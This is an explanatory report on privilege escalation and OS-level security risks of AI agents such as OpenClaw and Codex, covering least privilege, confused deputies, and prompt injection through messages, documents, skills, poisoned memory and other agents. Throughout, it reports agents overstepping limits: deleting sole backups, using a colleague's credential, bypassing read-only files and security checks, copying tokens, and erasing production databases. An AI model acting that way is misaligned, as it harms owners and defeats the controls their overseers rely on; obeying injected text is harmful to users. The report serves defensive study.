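# Privilege escalation and system-level security risks of AI agents with deep operating-system access

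## What does deep operating-system access give an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from the programmer Simon Willison. A tool is a program that the model can call, for example to search the web, send an email or run a command. An agent has deep operating-system access when its tools can run commands, change files and use stored passwords or keys on a real computer, much as the computer's owner can. This access consists of privileges, which are rights to perform security-relevant operations such as reading a file or installing software. Privilege escalation means gaining or using rights beyond those that someone meant to grant.

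Millions of people now use such agents. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people install on their own machines, passed 360,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub within about half a year of its first code, according to Pirch and colleagues (May 2026). Cochran (2026), in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, calls it the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history. Stars measure interest rather than use, and the best usage figures are for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). About a fifth of them were knowledge workers, who mostly made documents such as reports, spreadsheets and contracts. By late August the head of Codex put the number at 20 million, according to the Chinese technology news site Huxiu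 (*OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓*, 2026). The later count may include a sister product, ChatGPT Work, so some of the rise could come from a change in what OpenAI counts.

### How an operating system limits a program

A running program, called a process, has its own memory, which other processes normally cannot read. Each process runs under a user account, which determines the files it may open and the operations it may perform. Unix-like systems such as Linux and macOS have one account, root, that may do almost anything, including reading every user's files and replacing system software. An ordinary user can use a utility called sudo to run a single command as root, if the administrator has allowed it.

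The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces these limits. A process cannot access the disk or the network directly. It has to make a system call, a request to the kernel to do something such as open a file or start another program, and the kernel checks the account's rights before it complies. Saltzer and Schroeder described the hardware behind this in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The processor holds a bit that marks the privileged state, and only a supervisor program (the kernel, in today's terms) runs with the bit on. A user program can turn the bit on only with an instruction that also transfers control to the supervisor at a predetermined entry point.

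A credential, such as a password or an access key, proves the identity of a user or program to a system. Credentials extend an account's access beyond the machine. If a process can read the key to a company's cloud storage, the local kernel cannot limit what that process does in the cloud.

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and programs the code inside can reach. A container is a common type of sandbox that gives processes their own restricted view of the file system and network, but they still share the kernel with the rest of the machine. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer, including its own kernel.

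### One task, step by step

Pirch and colleagues explain the agent loop with an ordinary request: "Document the weather forecast for next week in a spreadsheet." The agent's runtime, the conventional program that surrounds the model, waits for events such as incoming messages or timers. When the request arrives, the runtime builds a prompt from the message, the session's history, relevant memories (here, where the user lives) and descriptions of the available tools, then sends it to the model.

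The model produces only text. When that text contains a tool call, the runtime parses the call, runs the tool, appends the result to the list of messages, and sends the list back to the model. For example, to save a weather forecast to a file, the model first outputs a call to a weather service, receives the forecast, and then outputs a call that writes the file. The loop stops when the model signals that it has finished or when the loop reaches a maximum number of rounds, and the runtime then sends the user a reply.

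A step is one model output, together with the tool call it makes and the result. A turn is one exchange that begins with a message to the agent, and it may contain many steps. The weather request, for example, takes one turn and at least two steps. A trajectory is the ordered record of all an agent's steps and the states they produce.

Suppose a standard OpenClaw installation handles the request. By default, it runs commands on the host machine without a sandbox and without asking anyone, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*. The table compares the rights the task needs with the rights the agent's process has under those settings.

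| Point in the task | Rights the task needs | Rights the process holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building the prompt | Read the message, the user's location and two tool descriptions | Read any file the user can read, including transcripts of earlier sessions |
| Fetching the forecast | Contact one weather service, perhaps with that service's key | Contact any address the machine can reach, with any credential stored in a readable place |
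| Writing the spreadsheet | Create one file in one folder | Change or delete any of the user's files and run any command |
| Reporting back | Send one reply to the person who asked | Send messages to anyone through each messaging account the user has connected |

The access needed changes from row to row, but the process has everything in the right-hand column from start to finish, because the rights belong to the account and the account stays the same. OpenClaw has had many software flaws, but this gap between the access needed and the access held would exist without them.

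Ordinary programs have the same gap. The kernel would allow a text editor running under someone's account to delete all of that person's photographs. But the editor's code determines in advance what it will do with its rights, and people can inspect that code. An agent's actions depend on what the model outputs at the time. This is true even when the agent uses skills, which are add-ons that describe how to do a task and may include their own programs. Pirch and colleagues point out that people often mistake a skill for a fixed workflow, when the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text.

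### Least privilege and ambient authority

The standard advice about such gaps is the principle of least privilege. In Saltzer and Schroeder's words, every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They recommended this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle applies even without an attacker. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. By this standard, as Pirch and colleagues argue, a weather skill should not have access to private email, and a spreadsheet skill should not have an unrestricted shell (the program that runs typed commands).

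Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to refuse access by default. If a designer wrongly leaves out a permission, something stops working and people notice, but a forgotten prohibition breaks nothing, so the security hole may stay open for years. OpenClaw instead allows commands to run by default. Its maintainers defend this as a deliberate choice for a personal assistant with a single trusted owner, though the same security guide advises people to begin with the smallest access that works. The maintainers have a point about usability, because people who must approve every command soon approve without reading. Saltzer and Schroeder also included ease of use among their principles, which they offered as warnings rather than absolute rules.

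Deciding which rights a general assistant needs is a harder problem than setting its defaults. The developer of a weather program can list the rights it needs when writing it, but a general assistant has to be ready for whatever its owner asks next. Over a year, those requests might require nearly every right the owner has. To follow least privilege, such an agent would need rights that change with the task, and ordinary user accounts do not work that way.

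An agent's operating-system permissions work by ambient authority, which means a program can use any right its account holds just by naming a resource. To open a file, the process gives the file's name, and the kernel checks whether the account may open it. The alternative is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to one particular object. A runtime built on capabilities could give a task, such as checking the weather, a ticket for one folder and nothing else. With ambient authority, a program can't mark a request as made for a particular task or person. This exposes it to the confused deputy problem, in which a requester with few rights misleads a program with many into using them on the requester's behalf.

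*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) defines an agent as a tuple *A* = (*M*, *T*, *E*, *P*), where *M* is the language model, *T* the set of tools, *E* the environment in which the tools run and *P* the authority available to the agent. Risk arises when *P* exceeds the minimum that the task requires and the excess passes through the tools, particularly when untrusted text influences the calls. A more reliable model may misuse its authority less often, but it does not reduce *P*, so the worst case is unchanged.

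Goel also ran an experiment with an agent built on GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model. The agent had five tools, including a shell and separate tools for reading and writing files. On a task that needed only the file tools, it went beyond the task's scope in four of ten runs, which Goel attributes to the agent using more powerful tools than it needed. Ten runs are too few to establish a rate, but they illustrate that an agent may use permissions it doesn't need even when no attacker is involved.

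### Three common deployments

A personal assistant on the user's own machine usually runs with that user's permissions. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, gives two examples of how people use one. In the first, the assistant watches an inbox for emails from a child's school and sends the parent a Telegram message when something important arrives. In the second, the owner's brother texts to ask which iPad the owner bought for their father, and the assistant searches the owner's email for the receipt and sends the brother the answer. The second task requires permission to search a whole mailbox and to write to other people in the owner's name. OpenClaw can also create scheduled jobs that keep running after the conversation ends. None of this requires root access, because the owner's ordinary account can already reach the documents, messages and keys that an intruder would most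 want. For a company that shares one assistant among its staff, OpenClaw's maintainers recommend a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container, with its own user account and no personal logins.

A coding agent needs a shell to run the software it tests. In the typical setup Goel describes, the agent works inside a container with write access to a shared file system and a network connection to the company's internal services. Access keys are stored in the container's environment variables, which are named values that a process normally passes to every program it starts. Any command the agent runs can therefore read the keys, whether or not it needs them. Pirch and colleagues are less concerned about hosted coding assistants and exclude them from their study, reasoning that vendors control the environment and its boundaries more tightly. Both views can be right, because a vendor can limit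 what a hosted environment contains, while a developer who starts an agent in a terminal gives it access to everything available from that terminal.

Some coding agents can also start an automated pipeline, the chain of jobs that builds, tests and releases software. Goel notes that these jobs often run with production credentials and permission to deploy, even when the agent runs in a tightly restricted container. An inventory of such an agent's rights therefore has to include the rights of everything it can start.

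For a cloud-hosted agent that serves a whole organization, the service credentials matter more than the local account. Goel's example is an assistant for developers that holds enterprise credentials for proprietary source code and internal services. An employee with no access to a repository can ask the agent to fetch something from it, and anyone who takes over that employee's account can do the same. Cloud agents can also work without broad, permanent credentials. When OpenClaw runs coding work on a temporary cloud machine, it issues credentials for that one assignment, which expire after ten minutes. The machine holds no permanent key to GitHub or to a cloud account.

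### Written instructions and enforced rules

The easiest way to restrict an agent to its task is to write limits into its prompt, such as "do not open private mail" or "do not delete anything without asking". The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied store such guidance, usually including security advice, in text files that become part of the prompt. This guidance influences the model but does not enforce the limits, and text that enters the prompt later can override it because current models cannot reliably separate instructions from data. The maintainers of OpenClaw likewise call such guardrails "soft guidance only".

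Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing text that the model treats as an instruction in material the agent reads. In the weather task, the forecast page might contain a sentence addressed to the agent. Even if only the owner can message the agent, the owner can still be exposed, because the text can arrive in a web page, email or attachment.

When the system enforces a rule, code outside the model checks the action, so the result does not depend on what the model has read. In OpenClaw's default container profile, for instance, processes have no network connection, cannot write to the root file system and do not run as root. If the model outputs a request to contact a website, the request will fail. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* cautions that the sandbox is not a perfect boundary. The ideal is what security engineers call a reference monitor, a component that checks every access against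 a policy and that the checked program cannot alter.

A policy enforced in code can still be permissive. According to OpenClaw's documentation, when an agent asks to change OpenClaw's own settings, the host first checks the agent's current authority. In a restricted run, a human must then approve the change, but under Full Access, the default, a permitted change goes through without a prompt.

A strict check on each action also doesn't rule out an exploit chain, a sequence of actions or flaws that together cause a breach none would cause alone. In the example of the brother and the iPad, the agent reads the owner's email and then sends part of what it found to somebody else, as the owner wanted. An injected instruction that chose a different email and recipient would produce the same two kinds of action in the same order, so a rule that permits reading mail and sending messages would allow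 both sequences.

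## When does an agent exceed its privileges?

In operating-system security, privilege escalation is either vertical or horizontal. In vertical escalation, an ordinary user or program gains the powers of a more privileged account, such as root. In horizontal escalation, it gains access to another account at the same level, as when one customer of an online bank gets into another customer's account. On Unix-like systems, an attacker can achieve either by exploiting a bug in a program or in the kernel, according to *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

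In both forms, someone ends up with access that the system's rules were supposed to deny. An agent can also do serious harm without gaining such access. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) describes an agent on a shared supercomputer that must find out why a job failed in project A. Its user also belongs to project B. If text planted in the job's log leads the agent to read project B's files, the system may record only permitted activity by that user, because the account has the right to read those files even though doing so goes beyond the debugging task.

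### Measuring an action against the task

Ji and colleagues define escalation relative to the user's request. For a request *q*, let *T_q* be the minimal set of actions needed to fulfil it. An agent escalates its privileges if, at any point in the run, it takes an action outside *T_q*. Actions include tool calls and messages to other agents, along with all their arguments.

Whether a tool call exceeds an agent's privileges depends on its arguments as well as the tool. In one experiment, a homeowner asks an agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker's text in that message substitutes a different ID. The agent reads the message and grants access as asked, but to the wrong person. That call is outside *T_q*, although a list of permitted tools would have allowed it.

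Ji and colleagues derive five classes of attack from the points at which an adversary can influence such a system:

- A malicious user puts the harmful instruction in the request itself.
- The instruction arrives in the result of a tool call.
- The instruction sits in a database that the agent searches for background information.
- One agent sends instructions to another that has more rights.
- An unvetted third-party agent takes unauthorized actions of its own.

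They also assume that the tools come from a trusted supplier and that agents exceed their privileges only when adversarial input prompts them to. They treat an agent working alone as trustworthy, but assume that a system of several agents may include third-party agents with untrusted instructions.

Taken literally, the definition implies that an agent that checks the weather twice has escalated its privileges, because one check was enough. Many tasks also have no single minimal set, since different approaches work equally well. Ji and colleagues call *T_q* "oracle-defined" and acknowledge that it is often unknown in advance, which makes it hard to enforce.

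A more serious problem is that the definition considers whether the request needs an action, but not whether the requester is entitled to that action. In Goel's example, an employee asks a company's agent to fetch something from a repository that the employee cannot open. The request requires reading the repository, so that action belongs to *T_q*. By the usual standards of computer security, however, the employee has gained access through a confused deputy.

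### Hardy's compiler

The term comes from Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), who described an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it a license to write to files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The trouble then unfolded in four steps:

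1. A user learned the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX, and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had a license for SYSX and allowed the request.
4. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to that directory. Checking for the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the user's. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and other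 things besides files needed protection. The last time Hardy wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

In Hardy's account, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff gave the compiler its license. Agents face the same problem whenever an owner connects another account. For example, letting an agent answer questions from anyone who writes in may be harmless until it can also read the owner's mail.

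Access lists do not solve the problem. An access list records which accounts may use a file. In the compiler case, the user supplied the file's name and the compiler supplied the right to write to it, and nothing in the request connected the two. The operating system could check only whether the compiler had access. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), argue that access-list systems cannot avoid separating a resource's name from the right to use it, because programs must refer to resources by names that carry no authority.

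A capability is a token that combines a resource's name with the right to access it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the user gives it another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file has no capability for that file to give the compiler. The compiler doesn't need to inspect file names, because its capabilities determine where it may write.

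Even with capabilities, a program that tries every token it holds until one works can become a confused deputy, as Miller and colleagues point out. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016) that capabilities cannot prevent all such attacks. Capabilities stop many attacks in which the adversary explicitly designates a resource, but an adversary can also influence which resource the deputy chooses from those it may already use. Restricting programs enough to close this gap would make the programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. Rajani and colleagues instead propose tracking provenance, which means recording where each value came from and, in the fullest version, what influenced the program's choices.

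This result matters for agents because prompt injection often works by influencing such choices. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies Hardy's phrase "serves two masters" to coding agents, whose masters are the person who installed the agent and whatever document or tool description it last retrieved. Capabilities could keep the agent away from files that nobody gave it, but a planted sentence could still affect what it does with the files it has. Authority is also harder to separate in an agent than in the compiler. Separate pieces of code wrote the compiler's statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could assign a different authority to each, but a language model receives the owner's request and the retrieved text in the same prompt.

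### Four kinds of misuse

The phrase "privilege escalation" can cover four different failures in agents, and they need different repairs.

| Case | Example | What failed | Main repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An overbroad right, used as granted | While tidying a folder, an agent deletes a file its owner needs | The permissions were wider than the task | Grant fewer rights, and require approval for irreversible actions |
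| A misled deputy | Text in a log leads an agent into another project's files | The agent used its rights for someone who lacked them | Tie each action to the authority of whoever caused it |
| A software flaw | A bug in a sandbox lets a command change files on the host | The code did not enforce its own access rule | Fix the bug |
| A found credential | An agent's own key fails, so it uses a colleague's | Possession of the key was enough to use it | Keep other people's keys out of reach |

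Only the software flaw fits the traditional picture of an attacker breaking an access rule, and it is the only case where a patch restores the intended boundary. In the other cases, the software may be working as designed. One incident can involve several of these failures, for example if planted text leads an agent to search for a key and use it.

An agent's use of a credential it finds is particularly hard to classify. The kernel lets the agent read the file that contains the credential, and the remote service accepts the credential. But the agent then acts as another user, which amounts to horizontal escalation.

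Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested whether three recent models would use a named colleague's credential when their own failed. They continued 100 real coding sessions, with another model writing the user's messages and the tool results. The user asked the agent to publish some code, and the colleague's valid credential was in a nearby file. The agent misused it in 1 to 6 of the 100 continuations, depending on the model.

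Under the definition by Ji et al., using the colleague's key arguably belongs to the minimal set, because it may be the only way to fulfil the request if the agent's own key doesn't work. Yet the user had no evident right to lend out a colleague's identity, and the agent should have stopped and reported the problem. A sound definition must therefore require both that the task calls for the action and that the person giving the task is entitled to authorize it.

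### The deleted backup

Suppose an agent has to free disk space and deletes the only backup of an important file. Its account has the right to delete the backup. The software has no bug, and nobody has planted any instructions.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small version of this case. Their test folder held two project files, two pieces of trash and an old settings file with the only copy of some production credentials. They asked four coding agents, in casual language, to tidy up. Three deleted the credentials. A test that checked only whether the trash was gone would have counted these runs as successes.

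Under the operating-system definition, this was not escalation, because the account had the right to make every deletion. The agent wasn't a confused deputy either, since it was working for one person and nobody misled it. Under the definition by Ji and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the task required deleting the backup. If deleting the trash was enough, deleting the backup was unnecessary. But if the request was to free ten gigabytes and only the backup was that large, the minimal set might include deleting it.

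Qu and colleagues instead call an action "overeager" if the prompt does not authorize it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive location, such as a folder of login keys. A redundant weather check no longer counts, and an action is not authorized just because it is needed. This definition works better for the backup case, where it classifies the deletion as a failure of authorization. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents that use skills, uses a similar criterion, based on whether the original task should have authorized the action.

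It is hard to determine what a prompt "implicitly" authorizes. Qu and colleagues had to decide this in advance for each prompt, and they acknowledge that their method works only where people can list the boundaries before the run. Nearly everyone would agree that a casual request to tidy up doesn't authorize deleting the only copy of a company's credentials, but people might disagree about old logs or unfinished drafts.

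The full benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Three products with permissive defaults (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) took an overeager action in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. The range was 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, so the software around the model made a large difference.

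Qu and colleagues chose scenarios that would separate cautious from reckless behavior, so these figures do not estimate how often agents overstep in everyday work. They checked 50 runs by hand and found that about a quarter of the runs their rules had flagged were false alarms, all in one type of scenario.

### Should authority follow the task?

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that users authorize a task, while operating systems grant access to resources. It proposes instead checking whether each external effect fits the declared task. Before starting, an agent would have to declare its inputs, outputs and network destinations, and the system would create only the interfaces that the declaration calls for. AgenticOS is a conceptual design, and the paper reports no tests of a working system.

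The main objection is that nobody can state intent exactly. Zhao and colleagues concede part of this, acknowledging that an agent might declare that it will analyze data while its code scans the network, and that no general method can determine in advance what arbitrary code will do. Their design therefore relies on restricted programming languages and runtime checks.

Those measures address mismatches between the declaration and the agent's behavior, but the declaration can also fail to match what the user wants. A person who asks the agent to free up disk space may have forgotten that a folder contains a backup. A declaration that allows the agent to delete files in that folder would also allow it to delete the backup, unless someone had thought to protect it when writing the declaration.

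Even so, a rough description of the task can rule out much unnecessary access, such as mail access for a weather task, without determining exactly what the user intended. For the uncertain cases, AgenticOS requires a person to confirm high-risk or irreversible actions. This could save the backup if the system recognizes that the deletion is irreversible and the user reads the request before approving it.

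Qu and colleagues also found that stating the scope of a task can change an agent's behavior. They ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code with and without a statement of what the user had authorized. Removing the statement raised the overeager rate from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, and by 17.2 and 11.9 percentage points with two other models. The effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 points in the larger benchmark, where other features of the scenarios also varied. Qu and colleagues conclude that agents match the wording of the statement instead of inferring the boundaries. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that agents tend to follow limits when people state them and often guess badly when people don't.

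### Escalation without an adversary

To limit the scope of their work, Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their privileges only when an adversary prompts them, although their definition also covers an agent that oversteps on its own. This assumption limits their defense, because its main rules detect sensitive actions that follow from untrusted sources. Those rules would miss an agent that oversteps when its owner asks it to free disk space, since the request involves no untrusted source.

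Real incidents contradict the assumption. In July 2025, before Ji and colleagues published their framework, an agent from the coding company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records. In 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the production database of the company PocketOS and the backup stored on the same volume. Qu and colleagues cite both as examples of agents that overstepped during ordinary work.

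Lim and Neo describe similar behavior that developers have reported in newer models. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, although the user had asked it only to keep the job alive. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had in rare cases tried to get around restrictions to achieve a user's goal, including a security check that blocked a version-control tool. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported "excessive proactiveness" in its Kimi K3 model.

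Most runs stay within bounds. Lim and Neo scored overreach on a scale from 1 to 10, and Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra averaged between 1.38 and 1.53. About seven in ten runs received the lowest score, and a small group of worse runs raised the averages.

In another scenario, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. All three models sometimes bypassed the protection. When the project's standing instructions explicitly prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped, but Kimi K3 still sometimes did it. A read-only setting is weak protection if the agent's account has permission to change it.

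## How does outside content gain influence over a privileged agent?

An agent reads a lot of text, such as emails, web pages and software documentation, written by people who have no permissions on its owner's machine. This text can still affect how the agent uses its own permissions through prompt injection.

### Data and instructions in one stream

Computers keep programs and data in the same memory, so an attacker who got a program to store the right data could sometimes make the processor run that data as code. Data Execution Prevention blocks the direct form of this attack. The operating system marks areas of memory as holding either data or code, and the processor does not run anything in a data area. The mark is separate from the contents, so the processor doesn't need to interpret them.

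Pirch and colleagues argue that agents have a harder version of the same problem because the owner's request and outside text reach the model in one prompt. The runtime can label a passage as untrusted, and training can make a model more likely to ignore commands in it, but nothing enforces the label the way a processor enforces its marks.

A strict separation would also prevent useful work. People ask agents to follow a project's installation guide or handle whatever a customer requests by email. They want someone else's text to determine what the agent does, within limits they rarely spell out.

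Developers can also overlook how much text reaches the model. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes flaws that let outsiders plant instructions in details about a Slack channel, the headers of error logs, and the names of linked resources and folders. The developers had treated all of these as information, which is reasonable in ordinary software, but any text in an agent's context (everything the model receives) can act as an instruction.

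### Five routes to the agent

Outside text takes effect through the agent's tool calls, so the outsider uses the agent's rights.

| Route | Whose rights the outsider can use | How long the text keeps its influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A message | The owner's, or the organization's if the agent is shared | Until it leaves the session's context |
| A web page or document | Those of the account that runs the agent | Until it leaves the context, and again each time an agent reads it |
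| A skill | Those of the account, for the skill's programs as well as its instructions | As long as the skill stays installed |
| Persistent memory | Those the agent has in later sessions | Until someone finds and deletes the entry |
| Another agent | Those of the agent that receives the text | As long as any affected agent can pass it on |

If outside content leads the agent to install a program or change a setting, the change remains after the session ends.

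**Messages.** OpenClaw lets owners list the people who may contact their agent. Several of its messaging integrations once checked senders against this list by display name or username, which people can change, so a stranger could pass as an approved contact. The developers fixed this by accepting only permanent account IDs. An account ID still doesn't show who wrote the text that an approved contact forwards.

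**Web pages and documents.** Prompt injection through a document can give an attacker control of the machine. *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a test in which researchers prepared a code repository with no malicious code, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, opened remote access to the computer while trying to fix an error. A connection opened this way normally has all the rights of the account that started the agent. In October, *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described agents that ran malware because of an instruction file in downloaded material.

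If the agent's account can use sudo without a password, an attacker who controls the agent can become root. But Suwansathit and colleagues note that escalation in agent systems often involves changing the rules about which commands the agent may run. This is a particular concern when an agent can change its own settings without a person's approval.

A skill can combine instructions with programs, so its risk is "neither pure code nor pure prompt" (Fang and Liu, 2026). Suwansathit and colleagues report that OpenClaw gave a loaded skill's instructions the same authority as the owner's and installed skills without verifying a digital signature.

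One skill bypassed the agent's permissions by exploiting users' trust in the agent. It posed as a Yahoo Finance tool and led the agent to tell users they needed an additional program, which was malware. Because the users ran the program themselves, OpenClaw's checks on commands never applied.

**Persistent memory.** Agents save notes for later sessions. The runtime also condenses the context when it grows too long, and Pirch and colleagues warn that this can preserve injected text. Memory poisoning means planting text in these stores. In February 2026, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* described skills that change what an agent does the next time it starts. The entries these skills write can remain after the owner removes the skills. A later session may also have more rights than the one in which the agent saved the text, for example if the owner has since connected a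 work mailbox.

**Other agents.** When agents exchange messages, one agent's output becomes another's input. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the spread of harmful instructions between agents "viral infection" and argues that repairing agents one at a time can't solve it. Each agent that receives the instructions also adds its own permissions to those the attacker can use. VirusTotal's February post included skills designed to spread this way, but there is much less public evidence about this route than about skills in general.

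### How a compromise moves through an agent

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming OpenClaw*, divide an agent's operation into five stages and demonstrate a failure at each.

| Stage | Effect in the case study | What a compromise passes on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initialization: the runtime loads settings and skills | A planted skill replaced a legitimate function, so an ordinary request produced output chosen by the attacker | A corrupted setup that later stages treat as trusted |
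| Input: the agent takes in messages and outside content | Text on a web page replaced the user's task | Planted instructions in the context, and possibly in memory |
| Inference: the model works with its context and memory | A false rule in memory made the agent refuse harmless requests in later sessions | False premises for the agent's plans |
| Decision: the agent chooses tools and their arguments | A request for a basic security check led to firewall changes and service restarts that made the system inaccessible | Tool calls that may each look justified |
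| Execution: the runtime carries out the calls | Steps that looked harmless on their own combined to exhaust the machine's resources | Changes to files, settings and other systems |

The last stage can also affect the first, because an agent that changes its own skills or settings changes what the runtime loads next time.

Deng and colleagues use the model to argue against defending only one point. Filtering web pages does little if the runtime has already loaded a malicious skill, and a sandbox cannot repair a poisoned memory. In the decision case, which involved no attacker, the agent started from an ambiguous request and took a series of steps that each seemed reasonable, so filtering its inputs would not have prevented the outage.

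The case studies show that these failures are possible, but not how often they occur. Deng and colleagues also propose a layer of defenses for each stage, but do not test the layers together. They describe the result as redundant protection, yet in their table ten of the fifteen threats, including malicious plugins, prompt injection and memory poisoning, are covered by only one layer each.

The table is partly too pessimistic, because it records which layers address a threat directly, not which ones limit the damage. For example, it doesn't count execution controls as a defense against prompt injection. But if a model follows a planted instruction to send away private files, a sandbox without a network connection can stop the files from leaving.

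### Why add a stage called context manipulation?

Security analysts often describe an intrusion as a kill chain, a series of stages an attacker passes through. In their taxonomy of OpenClaw's security advisories, which first appeared in March 2026, Suwansathit and colleagues use six stages: initial access, context manipulation, execution, credential access, privilege escalation and impact. They took five from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, and added context manipulation.

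In a conventional intrusion, an attacker who has placed malicious material on a machine still needs a way to run it, such as a software flaw or a person who opens the file. With an agent, the attacker may only need to change what the model treats as its task or as fact. The agent then makes the harmful tool call itself, using its own permissions, so a policy check that examines only the call cannot detect the problem.

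In the repository test, the attacker gained initial access when the repository arrived on the developer's machine. Context manipulation followed when the agent read misleading material while working on the error, and execution began when it ran the command that opened the connection. Without the added context manipulation stage, the account would omit how a downloaded folder led the developer's own trusted software to issue that command.

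Suwansathit and colleagues distinguish three ways around a policy. An attacker can get a forbidden command past the filter, install a skill that has the owner's authority, or manipulate the model's context. Context manipulation takes effect before the filter does, because it changes which commands the model produces. Only 11 of the 470 advisories they studied concern the context window. This small share is weak evidence that the risk is low, because advisories generally record flaws that developers can fix, and no patch to OpenClaw can make a model reliably separate data from instructions.

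The stage may not be as new as Suwansathit and colleagues suggest. Phishing also works by deceiving someone who has legitimate rights, as Pirch and colleagues point out. But an agent's runtime can record what the model read before each call, which nobody can do for an employee. A policy engine can use this record to treat a call differently when it follows untrusted text, as in the rules Ji and colleagues propose. Context manipulation therefore defeats checks on isolated calls more clearly than it defeats policy enforcement in general.

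### How many malicious skills are there?

On February 2, 2026, VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that scans files for malware, published an early analysis of OpenClaw skills, *From Automation to Infection*. It covered more than 3,016 skills and found malicious characteristics in hundreds of them. Some of the flagged skills only had poor security practices, such as excessive permissions. But VirusTotal identified all 314 skills from one publisher as malicious.

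Later counts vary widely:

- The security company Snyk found 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills from major marketplaces, or about 2%, according to Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*.
- The antivirus company ESET analyzed about 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026. It classed more than 3,000 as malicious, or about 0.3%, and around 25,000 as suspicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).
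- In October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) put the number at 6,637 of 35,878, or about 18%.

Each group examined a different collection of skills, so these percentages don't show a trend. VirusTotal's October figure covers skills that people submitted to it, which may include an unusually large share of suspicious ones. ESET's series tracks change over time better. Between March and May, its count of malicious skills rose from about 600 to more than 3,000, according to Paubox's *Researchers find thousands of malicious AI skills as technique spreads*. The number of skills it scanned grew faster, from 60,000 to nearly 900,000, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to 0.3%.

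None of these counts measures harm, which depends on how many people install a skill and what it then does. In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on one set with a clear effect, counted by the security company Acronis. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that a single family of malicious skills had 1.7 million downloads.

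### What marketplaces have changed

ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills, began scanning complete skill packages with VirusTotal in February (Underhill, 2026, *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*). It automatically approves skills that the scan finds safe and displays warnings on suspicious ones (Verma, 2026, *OpenClaw Turns to VirusTotal After Malicious Skills Expose Agent Security Gaps*). ClawHub has since combined VirusTotal's results with rule-based analysis and a scanner from Nvidia (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, *ClawHub Security Signals*). Another marketplace, skills.sh, added scanners from three security companies.

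Scanning has not kept malicious skills out. Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, found new ones that an account had published on ClawHub in May. Trail of Bits reported in *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) that the scanners it tested could miss malicious skills. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reported that a fake copy of a popular coding skill had passed three security scans and was still listed on skills.sh in late November.

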